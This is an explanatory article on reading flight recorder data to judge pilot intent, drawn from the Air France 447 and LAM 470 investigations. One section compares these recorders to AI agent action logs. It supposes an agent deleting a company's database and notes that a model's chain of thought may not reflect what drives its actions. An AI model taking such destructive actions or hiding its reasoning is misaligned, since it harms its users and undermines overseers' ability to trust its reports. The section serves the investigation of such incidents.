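# How flight recorder data separates deliberate from confused pilot inputs, and what carries over to AI action logs

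## What flight recorders store and what they cannot show

Airliners carry two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder (FDR) stores time-stamped measurements of the aircraft's controls, systems and motion, and the cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores speech, alarms and other sounds in the cockpit. After an accident, investigators use both to work out what the aircraft and crew did. In a few accidents, the controls worked, the crew's own inputs took the aircraft into the ground or the sea, and nobody survived to explain them. Investigators then have to judge from the recordings whether a pilot meant to crash or had lost track of what the aircraft was doing. Since 2025, people who investigate AI systems have faced a similar question, using command logs instead of flight data.

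Three crashes show the range of the problem in aviation. On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost its airspeed readings in cruise, stalled and fell into the Atlantic. All 228 people on board died. On 29 November 2013, LAM Mozambique 470, an Embraer 190 flying from Maputo to Luanda, left its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet and hit the ground in Namibia about seven minutes later. All 33 people on board died. On 24 March 2015, Germanwings 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, descended from 38,000 feet into the French Alps in just over ten minutes. All 150 people on board died.

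BEA, the French civil aviation safety investigation authority, investigated both Airbus crashes. Its *Final Report* (2012) covers Air France 447, and its *Final Report* (2016) covers Germanwings 9525. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2014) from Namibia's Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations sets out the recorder data for LAM 470 second by second.

### What the two recorders hold

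The Germanwings A320 carried the two recorders that regulations required. Its FDR's memory card could hold at least 25 hours of data, so it still contained that morning's entire outbound flight from Düsseldorf. The decoding document for the aircraft covers about 600 parameters. A parameter is one quantity recorded over time, such as a lever's position, the autopilot mode, the altitude, or whether a particular alarm is on. The number varies widely between aircraft, and the Air France A330 recorded about 1,300. The LAM Embraer had two units that each combined an FDR and a CVR, with about 141 hours of data.

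The Germanwings CVR could hold at least two hours of sound in standard quality and 30 minutes in high quality. BEA recovered six tracks from it. Four ran for 31 minutes and came from the co-pilot's microphone, the captain's microphone, the headset at the spare seat, and a microphone that picks up sound from the whole cockpit. The other two ran for just over two hours. One was a mix of the first three tracks, and the other was a lower-quality recording from the cockpit microphone. Besides speech, investigators heard a seat moving, the cockpit door opening and closing, the buzzer that people in the cabin use to request entry, and knocking.

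Investigators also heard breathing on both pilots' tracks throughout the flight, until seven seconds before the collision. BEA attributed it to the co-pilot because it was audible at times when the captain was talking and stopped while the co-pilot was eating, when he would have had to move the microphone away or take off the headset. That attribution is a well-supported inference, not something the CVR recorded directly. Breathing also does not show that a person is conscious, which is one reason to read the CVR alongside the control inputs that the FDR stored over the same minutes.

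The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) and flight data recorder (FDR) have to be put on a common clock before they can be read together, because the order of an alarm, a remark and a control movement affects how each is interpreted. For Germanwings, BEA first matched the CVR to the radio exchanges with the Marseille control centre, using the centre's time as the reference. It then matched the FDR to the CVR using the radio calls and alarms that appear on both. Air France 447 had so many alarms that BEA could align its recorders to about a tenth of a second. The LAM interim report, by Namibia's Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations, is less consistent and puts the impact at 11:16:04 in one place and 11:16:26 in another. The later time fits the flight data better, since the FDR registered a terrain alarm at 11:16:24.

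An FDR also stores only what its designers connected to it. On the Air France A330, it recorded the airspeed shown on the left-hand pilot's display and on a standby instrument. The pilot flying sat on the right, and the FDR did not normally store the speed on his display. If the left-hand value became invalid, the recorder substituted the right-hand one without marking the change. BEA had trouble reconstructing what the crew could see, above all the flight director crossbars, which are guidance lines on the display that tell a pilot where to point the nose. It also could not tell whether anyone had tried to re-engage the autopilot. It recommended a camera that films the instrument panel, and remarked that ten years of similar recommendations had produced no real progress. The missing display data is a serious gap for judging intent, because the FDR trace may look the same whether a pilot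 pulls on the controls to follow the display or pulls against what it shows.

### The flying a reader needs

An autopilot steers the aircraft toward targets that the pilot sets on a panel, such as the selected altitude. Changing this setting does not necessarily move the aircraft. To start the kind of descent that the Germanwings A320 made, a pilot has to select an altitude below the current one and then pull the selector knob. The autopilot then raises or lowers the nose to hold the target speed, while the automatic engine control, if it is on, reduces the engines to idle.

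Pilots can select the target speed in a similar way, up to the maximum operating speed (VMO), the highest speed at which the crew may fly the aircraft in normal service. VMO was 350 knots on the Germanwings A320. The Embraer's system also limits the selected speed to VMO. The altitude selector has an end point too, and the lowest value it accepts on the A320 is 100 feet. So a recorded entry of 100 feet or 350 knots may only mean that somebody turned a knob as far as it would go, without choosing that specific figure.

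An Airbus pilot flies by hand with a sidestick, a short lever beside the seat. Pulling it raises the nose, pushing it lowers the nose, and moving it sideways rolls the aircraft. While the autopilot is engaged, the FDR still records small movements of the stick, even though they have no effect on the flight path.

The angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air is called the angle of attack. If it grows too large, the smooth flow over the wing breaks down, lift drops and the aircraft sinks. This is a stall, and it can happen with the engines running normally. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle. People easily confuse angle of attack with how high the nose points. At the end of the Air France recording, the nose was 16 degrees above the horizon while the aircraft fell at nearly 11,000 feet a minute, so the air was reaching the wing from well below. The A330 did not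 show its pilots the angle of attack directly.

Normally, the A330's flight control computers keep the angle of attack below the stalling angle, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. After certain failures, the aircraft switches to a reduced mode called alternate law, which lacks this protection and has only a stall warning, made up of a voice calling "stall", a cricket sound and a warning light. In cruise at Mach 0.8 (eight tenths of the speed of sound), the normal angle is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the warning, according to BEA. The warning also stops when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because the system then treats its angle readings as invalid. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms, but silence after a stall warning can therefore mean either that the pilot has recovered or that the aircraft is so far into the stall that the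 system is rejecting its angle readings.

The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) sounds when the aircraft is closing on the terrain, with calls such as "pull up". It comes late in a crash of this sort. On both the LAM and the Germanwings flights, the first GPWS alarm came 25 seconds before the recording ended. Two general alerts, Master Caution and Master Warning, draw the crew's attention to faults and dangers elsewhere in the aircraft. The FDR stores each of them as on or off, so it shows when an alert was absent as well as present.

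### Three meanings of "deliberate"

Calling a pilot's action deliberate can mean that a person rather than a machine made the input, that the person intended the input, or that the person intended the crash. When a pilot's sleeve catches a switch, the input is deliberate only in the first and weakest sense. A pilot who pulls the stick back to escape a dive that is not happening has made a deliberate input, meaning a control action he meant to make, whatever outcome he expected. This differs from a deliberate crash, which the pilot meant to bring about.

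Recorder data usually show whether a person made an input. On LAM 470, the FDR tracked the position of the handle for the speed brakes, panels on the wing that add drag, so when the recorded position changed, someone had almost certainly moved the handle. But the automatic engine control on the same flight switched off twice, and the FDR did not directly record a button press. Namibia's Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations reasoned that a failure would have triggered a caution, found none, and concluded that someone had switched it off. Flight data also do not identify who made an input. Namibia's final report, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives dates to 15 April 2016, attributes the inputs to "the person believed to be the Captain".

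No sensor measures whether a pilot meant to make an input, so investigators infer intent from the form of the action. Turning a knob and then pulling it is harder to do by accident than brushing a lever, and a series of adjustments that all work toward one result is harder still. The inference is often easy, which is perhaps why writers leave it unstated. The Namibian investigators described the engine control's disengagement as "manually performed" and an air-conditioning unit as "intentionally deactivated", relying both times on the same sort of evidence, a caution that never came on. The second phrase adds a claim about intent. That may be a small step in an otherwise normal cockpit, but the missing caution does not establish intent.

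Flight recorders do not store a pilot's intent, so investigators have to infer whether a crash was deliberate. They need to consider what the pilot could see and understood at the time, how he responded to warnings, and what else could explain the same inputs. Some of this evidence may have to come from outside the aircraft, such as from medical records. BEA judged that the Air France crew "likely never understood" what had failed, and it classed the Germanwings crash as "deliberate flight into terrain". Both conclusions required inference beyond the recorded data, though the evidence for them differs in kind and strength.

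### What a safety investigation is for

These judgements come from safety investigations, whose only aim is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets this rule in *Annex 13* (2024) to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) puts the same principle into EU law and keeps safety investigations separate from judicial proceedings. When BEA calls a crash deliberate, it is therefore making a finding about cause, and a court would have to establish guilt separately.

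The separation is harder to maintain when the recordings point to a crime. ICAO calls such a crime an "act of unlawful interference", which Annex 17 to the same convention defines to include hijacking, sabotage and the use of an aircraft "for the purpose of causing death". That definition depends on what the person was trying to bring about, which recorders do not measure, so it would be unworkable if investigators had to be certain before acting on it. Annex 13 instead requires them to ensure that the security authorities are told as soon as they know of or suspect such an act. ICAO's *Informs acts of unlawful interference*, a set of training slides, advises that investigators need not be absolutely sure, and a sample procedure for an invented country allows one hour for the first assessment. ICAO advises that the safety investigation should then continue alongside the judicial one and still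 produce a final report.

Searchers found the CVR on the afternoon of the Germanwings crash, and it reached BEA the next day. After the readout, BEA thought unlawful interference was probable. The European regulation and a standing arrangement with the French Ministry of Justice required BEA to pass the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities immediately but allowed it to continue its own investigation, which it did. BEA did not receive the FDR until 2 April, so its suspicion was at first based on the audio recording.

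In March 2026 ICAO acknowledged that, when unlawful interference was suspected, states had terminated some safety investigations or transferred them entirely to other organisations, and that final reports had come late or never appeared. Its amendment to Annex 13, prompted by recent accidents of this kind, becomes applicable in November 2028. Published evidence of what deliberate crashes look like in flight data therefore comes from a small and uneven set of cases, including Germanwings and LAM 470, where investigators finished their work and published it.

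### Recorders and AI logs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to software tools. Its action log records, in order, the instructions it received, the commands it issued, the results the tools returned and the messages it sent. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text produced before an action or answer. The commands correspond roughly to the FDR, since both record what was done, and the chain of thought to the CVR. Suppose an agent deletes a company's database. An investigator can ask whether the agent or another program issued the command, whether the command was meant to delete anything, and whether losing the data was the aim or a by-product of a confused attempt at something else. As with an FDR, the investigator can often tell from the log who issued the command but must infer the rest. The comparison with the CVR is weaker,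 because a cockpit microphone picks up whatever sound there is, while the model itself writes its chain of thought, which may not reflect everything that drives its actions.

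## Air France 447: why investigators read a sustained pull on the stick as confusion

Air France 447 stalled near 38,000 feet and fell for about three and a half minutes. For much of that time the pilot flying was pulling back on his sidestick. BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447 on 1st June 2009* (2011), a short early update, describes his inputs as "mainly nose-up". Pulling back keeps a stalled aircraft stalled, and the stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. BEA concluded that the crew never understood they were stalling, though those facts alone would also fit a pilot who wanted to crash. It based this conclusion on what the pilots could see and hear, how that compared with what they did and said, and how other crews had behaved after the same failure.

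### From the autopilot disconnection to the sea

The airline had assigned three pilots to the flight because of its length. The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit to rest at 2:01:58 (all times are UTC). The co-pilot in the right seat was flying. He was 32 and had 2,936 hours, 807 of them on this type. The co-pilot in the left seat was 37 and had more than twice as many hours in total, with 4,479 on the type. The pilot flying was uneasy about the weather ahead. He had said that the air was too warm for the aircraft to climb out of the cloud, and at about 2:06 he warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence, adding "I'll call you when we're out of it".

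At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls changed to alternate law, which has no protection against a stall. A gust rolled the aircraft more than eight degrees to the right before either pilot moved his stick. The pilot flying said "I have the controls", moved the stick from side to side nearly as far as it would go, and pulled it back. Within about ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon. The stall warning sounded twice in that time, for less than a second each.

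At 2:10:16 the left-seat co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds". By then the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which an A330 at that height can only do by losing speed. He noticed the climb and, at 2:10:27, twice told the pilot flying to go back down, according to the cockpit recording recounted in *Sustained Stall* (Lacagnina, 2012). The pilot flying pushed the nose down several times and the rate of climb fell to 700 feet a minute, but the aircraft kept rising. At about 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display recovered and showed 223 knots, roughly 50 fewer than before the climb.

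The stall warning sounded again at 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet and an angle of attack of about 6 degrees, and this time it continued. The pilot flying pushed the thrust levers to the take-off and go-around setting (TOGA), the highest available, and pulled back on the stick. Within seconds the airframe was vibrating, probably from buffet, the shaking caused by disturbed airflow before a stall. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, with an angle of attack of 16 degrees, and began to fall. Meanwhile the automatic trim system moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed until the end of the flight.

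At 2:11:37 the left-seat co-pilot said "controls to the left" and took over. The pilot flying took control back almost immediately, without announcing it. The captain returned at 2:11:42, and within seconds the stall warning stopped. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The warning then came and went for the rest of the descent. At about 2:13:47 both co-pilots were moving their sticks at the same time, and the pilot flying said "go ahead you have the controls". The ground proximity warning began at 2:14:17, and the recordings stopped 11 seconds later.

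### The first pull and the long one

The BEA used a simulation to check whether the pilot or the weather had caused the climb. It fed in the recorded stick and thrust inputs and simulated the flight up to 2:10:54, after which the aerodynamic model was no longer valid. The pilot's inputs caused nearly all of the pitching. Without them, the simulated aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side, but its altitude would have changed very little.

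His first pull is fairly easy to explain. The nose had dropped by two degrees in the turbulence just before the autopilot disconnected. The iced probes had also affected the altitude reading, because the aircraft uses its measured Mach number to correct the pressure from which it calculates altitude. The right-hand display probably showed a sudden loss of about 330 feet and a descent of about 600 feet a minute, neither of which was real. A pilot who noticed this would want to raise the nose. To explain why he pulled so hard, BEA pointed to startle, his lack of practice in hand-flying at high altitude, and controls that now responded differently in roll than in pitch.

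The investigators found it much harder to explain why he went on pulling. He might have done it without knowing, since a pilot who sits awkwardly might drag the stick back each time he makes a large sideways movement. BEA therefore examined his seat, which salvage crews had raised from the seabed, and found that its position and the armrest setting suited a man of his build. The FDR also showed that he had not pulled the stick back when he moved it sideways during the control check, while taxiing at Rio de Janeiro. On this evidence BEA excluded a poor flying position "with reasonable certainty" (the quotation corrects a small misprint in the English edition).

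Several explanations remained for the pull on the stick. The pilot's attention may have been on the roll, the speed or the fault messages. He may have begun, more or less consciously, the climb he had wanted before the autopilot disconnected, or felt drawn to the clear sky just above the cloud. He may have been too overloaded to make sense of the situation and fly at the same time. Turbulence may have kept him from noticing how the aircraft was responding.

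Whether the pull was deliberate depends on which of these possibilities is right. It was deliberate if the pilot was carrying out his plan to climb, but if he was absorbed in levelling the wings, he may hardly have known that he was pulling. BEA did not choose between them. It could tell from his sideways inputs that he wanted the wings level, but it wrote that it was "not possible to determine what the PF's target was" in pitch ("PF" is the pilot flying). Later in the same report, it described the climb as "initially more or less deliberate". Lacagnina writes that the pilot "inadvertently commanded" the steep nose-up attitude, which is more than the investigators had established.

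BEA's finding of confusion depends on whether the pilot understood what pulling was doing to the aircraft, not on whether he meant to pull. BEA did not list a wish to crash among its explanations for the long pull, and did not argue against it at that point, so the case against it has to come from the other evidence.

### Remedies for two opposite emergencies

At 2:10:47 the pilot flying reduced thrust, a sensible response to flying too fast. Four seconds later the stall warning sounded and he selected full thrust, which is part of the response to flying too slowly. Less than a minute after that he said "I have the impression we have speed", moved the levers to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. The BEA called these "antagonistic actions", because some were responses to an overspeed and others to a stall. It grouped the nose-up inputs with the overspeed responses, since raising the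 nose slows an aircraft.

These lever movements are hard to reconcile with a plan to crash. Each is a recognised response to some emergency, but together their effects cancel out. A pilot with a clear aim would more likely have made inputs that all worked toward it.

He also had reasons to fear that the aircraft was flying too fast. The fault messages gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The air was loud, and the airframe was shaking. Some of the crew's training material linked this kind of shaking, called buffet, with overspeed as well as with stalling, although on the A330 it occurs only on the approach to a stall. The speed display also has an arrow that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead, and it probably showed the aircraft accelerating at about the time the second stall warning began. BEA attributed part of this indicated acceleration to ice clearing from the right-hand probe. The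 measured speed jumped from a false low value back to the true one, and the computer treated the jump as a gain in speed.

After selecting full thrust (TOGA), the pilot flying asked, "I'm in TOGA, right?" BEA suggested that he may have been unsure where he had put the levers, or may not have understood why full thrust wasn't stopping the stall warning. Near the ground, the stall procedure of the time combined full thrust with a nose-up attitude of about 12.5 degrees. He may have remembered that figure and forgotten that it was meant for take-off. At 38,000 feet the engines had too little extra thrust for this, and only lowering the nose would have worked.

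The CVR recorded clearer signs of confusion. Shortly before his colleague took over, the pilot flying said "I don't have control of the plane at all". When the captain came back, the left-seat co-pilot said he did not understand what was happening and that they had "tried everything". People don't always mean what they say, but these remarks fit the control inputs the FDR recorded over the same seconds.

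The calls to the captain mainly reveal the state of mind of the left-seat co-pilot, who wanted him back. They began at 2:10:50, and the CVR picked up five call signals to the rest area between 2:11:10 and 2:11:27. The pilot flying's acceptance of correction is better evidence that he was confused. He agreed to descend when told to, made nose-down inputs, and offered the controls to his colleague near the end. However, he also took control back at about 2:11:38, which points the other way, and BEA could not explain why he did it. BEA treated it as a sign that the division of work between the two men had broken down, which is plausible, but the recordings don't establish it.

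### How the stall warning misled the crew

The stall warning was misleading in different ways at different times. Following its behaviour in order makes the crew's failure to respond to it look less like defiance, although at first this looks more like defiance than any other evidence does.

The first two bursts of the stall warning were shorter than they should have been. The pilot's pull should have kept the warning going until about 2:10:15 and set it off again two seconds later. But the angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the Mach number, and the iced probes made the measured Mach number far too low. This raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle of attack, and the warning stopped. The crew heard only a fragment of it, and the left-seat co-pilot asked "What is that?" BEA thought he probably considered the warning irrelevant, perhaps because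 he did not yet know that the stall protection was gone.

The stall warning competed with another alarm, a tone indicating that the aircraft had left its selected altitude. The tone sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the second stall warning. At 2:10:47 one of the pilots pressed the lit Master Caution button, possibly to silence the tone, but the button that would have silenced it was the unlit one beside it. BEA cited experiments in which people under a heavy workload favoured what they saw over what they heard and missed critical alarms. The speed limits had disappeared from the display, so the crew had no specific visual sign of a stall to confirm the spoken warning.

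From about 2:11:45 the warning was also reversed. The sequence ran like this:

1. With the nose high and the aircraft falling, air reached the forward-facing probes from far below, and the measured speed dropped under 60 knots.
2. The system then rejected its angle-of-attack readings, and the warning stopped, although the stall was deeper than before.
3. When the pilot lowered the nose, the angle of attack fell somewhat, the measured speed rose, and the system accepted the readings again.
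4. Those readings were still above 35 degrees, so the warning restarted.
5. When he pulled back, the measured speed fell and the warning stopped again.

The warning therefore started when the pilot took the right action and stopped when he took the wrong one. It restarted ten times after 2:11:45. BEA matched two of these restarts, at 2:12:52 and 2:13:52, to nose-up inputs and judged that the pilot appeared to be reacting to the warning.

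The reversal explains less of the crash than popular accounts sometimes suggest. It came after the first pull, the climb and 54 seconds of continuous warning, so it cannot explain any of them. By then, in BEA's view, it was doubtless too late to recover the aircraft. The reversal probably misled the captain most, who entered the cockpit as the alarm stopped and then heard it come and go. When judging intent, investigators cannot treat a nose-up input in those last minutes as defiance of the alarm, because pulling the nose up also made the alarm stop.

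### Rebuilding the flight director

The long pull between 2:10:51 and 2:11:45 needs another explanation, and the flight director's crossbars may be part of it. The FDR recorded whether the bars were displayed but not their position, so BEA had to calculate the position.

The calculation required the missing right-hand airspeed, which investigators reconstructed from fault messages in the memory of two recovered flight management computers, maintenance messages the aircraft had transmitted, and the FDR. They could not tell whether the right-hand probe had stayed frozen for as long as the evidence allowed or cleared as early as possible, so their result is a range of bar positions, narrow at some times and wide at others.

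The flight director bars disappeared at 2:10:08, returned for four seconds at 2:10:17, and returned again at 2:10:26 in a different mode. They were now set to a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, about the rate at which the pilot was already climbing, rather than a return to his cruising altitude. At first they indicated a lower nose, and his inputs were consistent with that. Then they indicated a higher nose while his colleague was asking him to descend. From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 they stayed on with a target climb of 1,400 feet a minute, so they were indicating a climb during nearly all of the continuous stall warning.

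Only a small line of text on the display showed that the mode had changed, and neither pilot mentioned it. BEA also thought that the flight director's bars became more credible when they vanished and returned, because a pilot could assume that they came back only when their guidance was valid. Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which tells the crew to switch the flight director off.

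The BEA concluded that the pilot "likely attempted to track" the flight director bar. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports. During the long pull, the nose was on average slightly higher than the bars indicated. The bars were also missing for most of the first pull, so they cannot have caused it. A match between the bar's calculated position and the recorded stick input also does not prove that the pilot was looking at the bar.

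The reconstruction also makes it harder to attribute the pilot's nose-up inputs to the reversed stall warning alone. The flight director bars came back between 2:12:52 and 2:12:58, still set for a climb, at the same time as the first of the two nose-up inputs that BEA matched to the warning. The pilot may have been silencing the warning, following the bars, or both. None of these explanations requires that he wanted to crash.

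### What other crews did

BEA wanted more than a psychologically plausible explanation, so its human factors group asked what would have happened "if another crew were substituted for this one". For a partial answer, BEA used recorded data and crew reports to study 13 earlier cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. It also compared statements from crews in 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13.

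None of the 13 crews appeared to have carried out the unreliable airspeed procedure. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and almost all the crews who heard it considered it surprising and irrelevant. They had some reason to, since in all but one case turbulence, rather than a distinct control input, triggered the warning when the margin to it was small, and the flights continued safely.

Ignoring a warning is evidence of intent only if crews who want to survive rarely ignore it. Many of the other crews who heard the same alarm in the same circumstances doubted it, and they plainly wanted to survive. The pilot's weak response to the first short warnings on Air France 447 is therefore almost no evidence that he meant to crash.

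The comparison does not apply to the rest of the flight. BEA described only the lack of reaction to the first warning as likely to recur with other crews. The 13 earlier crews had kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents made after a stall warning. None climbed 3,000 feet and held the nose up through nearly a minute of continuous stall warning, as the Air France 447 crew did. The sample is also small and includes only flights that ended safely, and the recorders did not always store the stall warning.

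The closest parallel is a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003, which BEA discussed separately because it had no crew report. After at least two probes iced over, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees and the angle of attack 10 degrees. When the stall warning sounded, the pilots pushed the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The case supports BEA's account of the first pull on Air France 447, since another crew also pulled abruptly after this kind of failure, but the sustained pull remains unusual.

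### Training, design and handling

People who accept that the crew was confused still disagree about what to blame. BEA's list of causes includes the pilot's "inappropriate control inputs", and the simulation lends some support to blaming them, since the aircraft would have stayed near its altitude without them. Others stress training. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable airspeed procedure at high altitude, and their stall exercises were at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response.

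The cockpit's design is the third possible explanation. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but they did not display a message about it. The pilots saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and had to work out the cause themselves. BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, and it questioned whether the flight director should reappear automatically. The three explanations are compatible, since each accounts for part of what happened, and they differ mainly in the changes they support.

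The French courts have also disagreed. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus in 2019, but it later went to trial, and a court acquitted both companies in 2023. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of involuntary manslaughter. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court held them "solely and entirely responsible", cited known probe icing and inadequate pilot training, and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions and the 2019 dismissal, and announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Air France said it would appeal too, and AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reported that the case could continue for years.

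## LAM Mozambique 470: inferring intent from alarms that never sounded

Much of the evidence that the Air France crew was confused comes from what the pilots said to each other. On LAM 470, the CVR recorded no conversation in the cockpit for about the last twelve minutes. One pilot had left, the autopilot flew the whole descent, and whoever remained put no force on the control columns. Namibia's investigators first had to establish whether a person or a fault had changed the aircraft's settings, which BEA could read from sidestick data in the Air France case. For several changes, their evidence was that the FDR had not recorded an alarm.

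### From the cockpit door to the ground

The first officer, who was 24 and had 101 hours on the Embraer 190, was flying. The captain was 49 and had more than 9,000 hours in total. They had been chatting amicably about politics when the first officer said he needed the toilet and asked whether the captain had the controls. The captain answered "no problem", and the CVR recorded the door unlocking and the latch closing again.

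AeroInside's *LAM E190 over Botswana/Namibia on Nov 29th 2013, captain intentionally crashed aircraft*, which reproduces passages from Namibia's final report, puts this exchange 1 hour 50 minutes into the flight. That would be the moment of the crash if measured from take-off at 09:26. The investigators were probably counting from the start of the voice recording, which would mean the first officer left at about 11:04 UTC.

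The FDR then recorded these changes. The right-hand column gives the explanations from the interim report by Namibia's Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations.

| Time (UTC) | Recorded change | Investigators' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11:06:36 | Selected altitude goes from 38,000 to 4,288 feet, then (from 11:06:52) to 1,888 and 592 | A person turned the knob; the CVR has matching clicks |
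| 11:07:25 | Airflow from one of two air-conditioning units drops to near zero for 76 seconds | A person switched it off; no caution |
| 11:07:41 | Autothrottle (the automatic engine control) disengages | A person switched it off; no caution |
| 11:08:31 | Autopilot changes from holding altitude to a descent mode | A person pressed two buttons; a computer failure would have led to another mode |
| 11:08:42 | Autothrottle re-engages and the thrust levers move to idle | A person re-engaged it; the levers then moved automatically |
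| 11:09:01 | Autothrottle disengages again | A person switched it off; no caution |
| 11:09:26 | Thrust levers advance, then return to idle by 11:09:35 | A person moved them, since the autothrottle was off |
| 11:09:52 | Target speed changes from automatic to manual | A person turned the speed knob |
| 11:10:54 | Speed brake handle moves to open and stays there | A person moved it; the FDR tracks the handle itself |
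| 11:12:52 | Pressure in both engine air supplies drops to near zero | A person switched them off; no caution |
| 11:13:27 | Master Caution comes on for six seconds | None found |
| 11:16:01 | First ground proximity alert; last change to the target speed | A person adjusted the speed |

The aircraft stayed level for about two minutes after the selected altitude was first changed, because the autopilot was still holding 38,000 feet. During that time, anyone could have turned the altitude knob back without consequence. The descent mode came on at 11:08:31, and radar shows the aircraft leaving its cruising altitude at 11:09:07.

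The autopilot was descending toward a final setting of 592 feet, about 3,000 feet below the ground at the crash site. *Human tragedy of the LAM Mozambique air crash* (Moores, 2016) gives the site's elevation as 3,390 feet above sea level in the interim report and 3,600 in the final report. The first setting, 4,288 feet, would have kept the aircraft several hundred feet above the site, so only the second and third settings would take it into the ground there.

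The person at the controls probably dialled 4,300, 1,900 and 600 feet, which the FDR stored in steps of 16 feet. Rounding each of these down to a multiple of 16 gives exactly the recorded values of 4,288, 1,888 and 592.

According to Moores's account of the final report, the first officer began banging on the door just under seven minutes after he left. Fear of Landing's *Mozambique (LAM) Flight 470* (2016), also based on that report, describes someone trying the door earlier, while the altitude settings were still changing. The later time fits the passage AeroInside reproduces, in which the sounds at the door come just before the speed brakes open. The knocking grew louder and an automated voice repeated "high speed", but nobody in the cockpit spoke.

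### The logic of the missing caution

An autothrottle can disengage because it has failed or because someone has switched it off. In a footnote, the investigators explained how they chose between these. With the steps written out, their argument runs as follows:

1. If the autothrottle had failed, the crew would have seen a caution message, and the FDR would have recorded Master Caution as active.
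2. When the autothrottle disengaged at 11:07:41, Master Caution was inactive.
3. The autothrottle had therefore not failed.
4. If it had not failed, a person must have disengaged it.

They applied the same reasoning to the second disengagement, the air-conditioning unit, and the supplies of bleed air, which is compressed air from the engines for the cabin.

The first step assumes that the alert system was working, that it covers every way an autothrottle can fail, and that the FDR captured its output. The fourth step assumes that no normal automatic function would have disengaged the autothrottle at that point. These assumptions are reasonable for a one-year-old airliner, but the interim report does not discuss them.

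A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable it is under one explanation than under another. Suppose, for illustration, that one autothrottle failure in a hundred produces no caution, and that switching the autothrottle off by hand never produces one. The missing caution is then a hundred times more probable if a person switched the autothrottle off than if it failed. The ratios for four such changes can't be multiplied to get a hundred million, because a single fault in the alert system could have suppressed all four cautions.

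The best evidence against this worry is the Master Caution that the investigators could not explain. It came on at 11:13:27, after all four unalerted changes, so the alert worked and the FDR was recording it at that point. A fault could have hidden the alerts for all four changes and then cleared itself, but there is no evidence of one.

The investigators considered whether the descent mode resulted from a failure of the flight management system (the computer that stores and follows the route) or from a manual selection. A failure would have returned the autopilot to its basic vertical mode, which holds a fixed flight path angle. The FDR instead recorded flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. The autopilot also kept steering along the planned route, which it could not have done without the computer. This is stronger evidence than a missing caution, because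 the recorded mode differs from the one a failure would have produced.

At least one change in the table was automatic. After someone re-engaged the autothrottle at 11:08:42, it moved the thrust levers to idle, as it should when the selected altitude is below the aircraft. Mail & Guardian's *Mozambican airline crash 'intentional', says probe* (2013) confused manual and automatic changes when it reported that the position of the speed brakes proved manual control of the throttle.

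### What the simulator could check

The investigators then tested their interpretation in a Level D flight simulator, the highest standard, at the airline Azul's training centre in Brazil. Embraer's test pilots reproduced the flight from 11:04:04 to 11:16:25, using the commands in the FDR data. Brazil's accident investigation agency and Mozambique's representative took part. The investigators found the simulator's behaviour "very close to the parameters recorded" on the aircraft and also replicated the shutdown of the air-conditioning unit.

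The simulator run showed that ordinary commands to a healthy aircraft are enough to produce the recorded descent. It is weaker evidence that a fault could not have produced the same data. Failing the autothrottle and the air-conditioning unit in turn, to see whether a caution appeared, would have tested this more directly, but the interim report mentions no such run. Even that test would be unlikely to reveal a failure the designers had overlooked, because a simulator reproduces the alerts its makers programmed.

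According to the final report, simulator work also showed that a pilot could still have recovered the aircraft after the first ground proximity alert. The FDR recorded the last change in target speed in the same second as that alert, 25 seconds before the end. Somebody was therefore conscious and working the controls at that point, which rules out a pilot who had collapsed after setting up the descent.

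### The caution at 17,000 feet and the thrust levers

The Master Caution sounded at 11:13:27, as the aircraft passed 17,000 feet, 35 seconds after the bleed air pressure dropped at 11:12:52. The investigators wrote that it was "not yet possible to correlate this message with any abnormal system behaviour". It may have been a delayed alert about the air supply, though the interim report does not suggest this. If it was, the lack of an immediate caution would be poor evidence that a person had shut off the bleed air, because a failure might also have taken half a minute to trigger an alert. The argument about the autothrottle would be unaffected.

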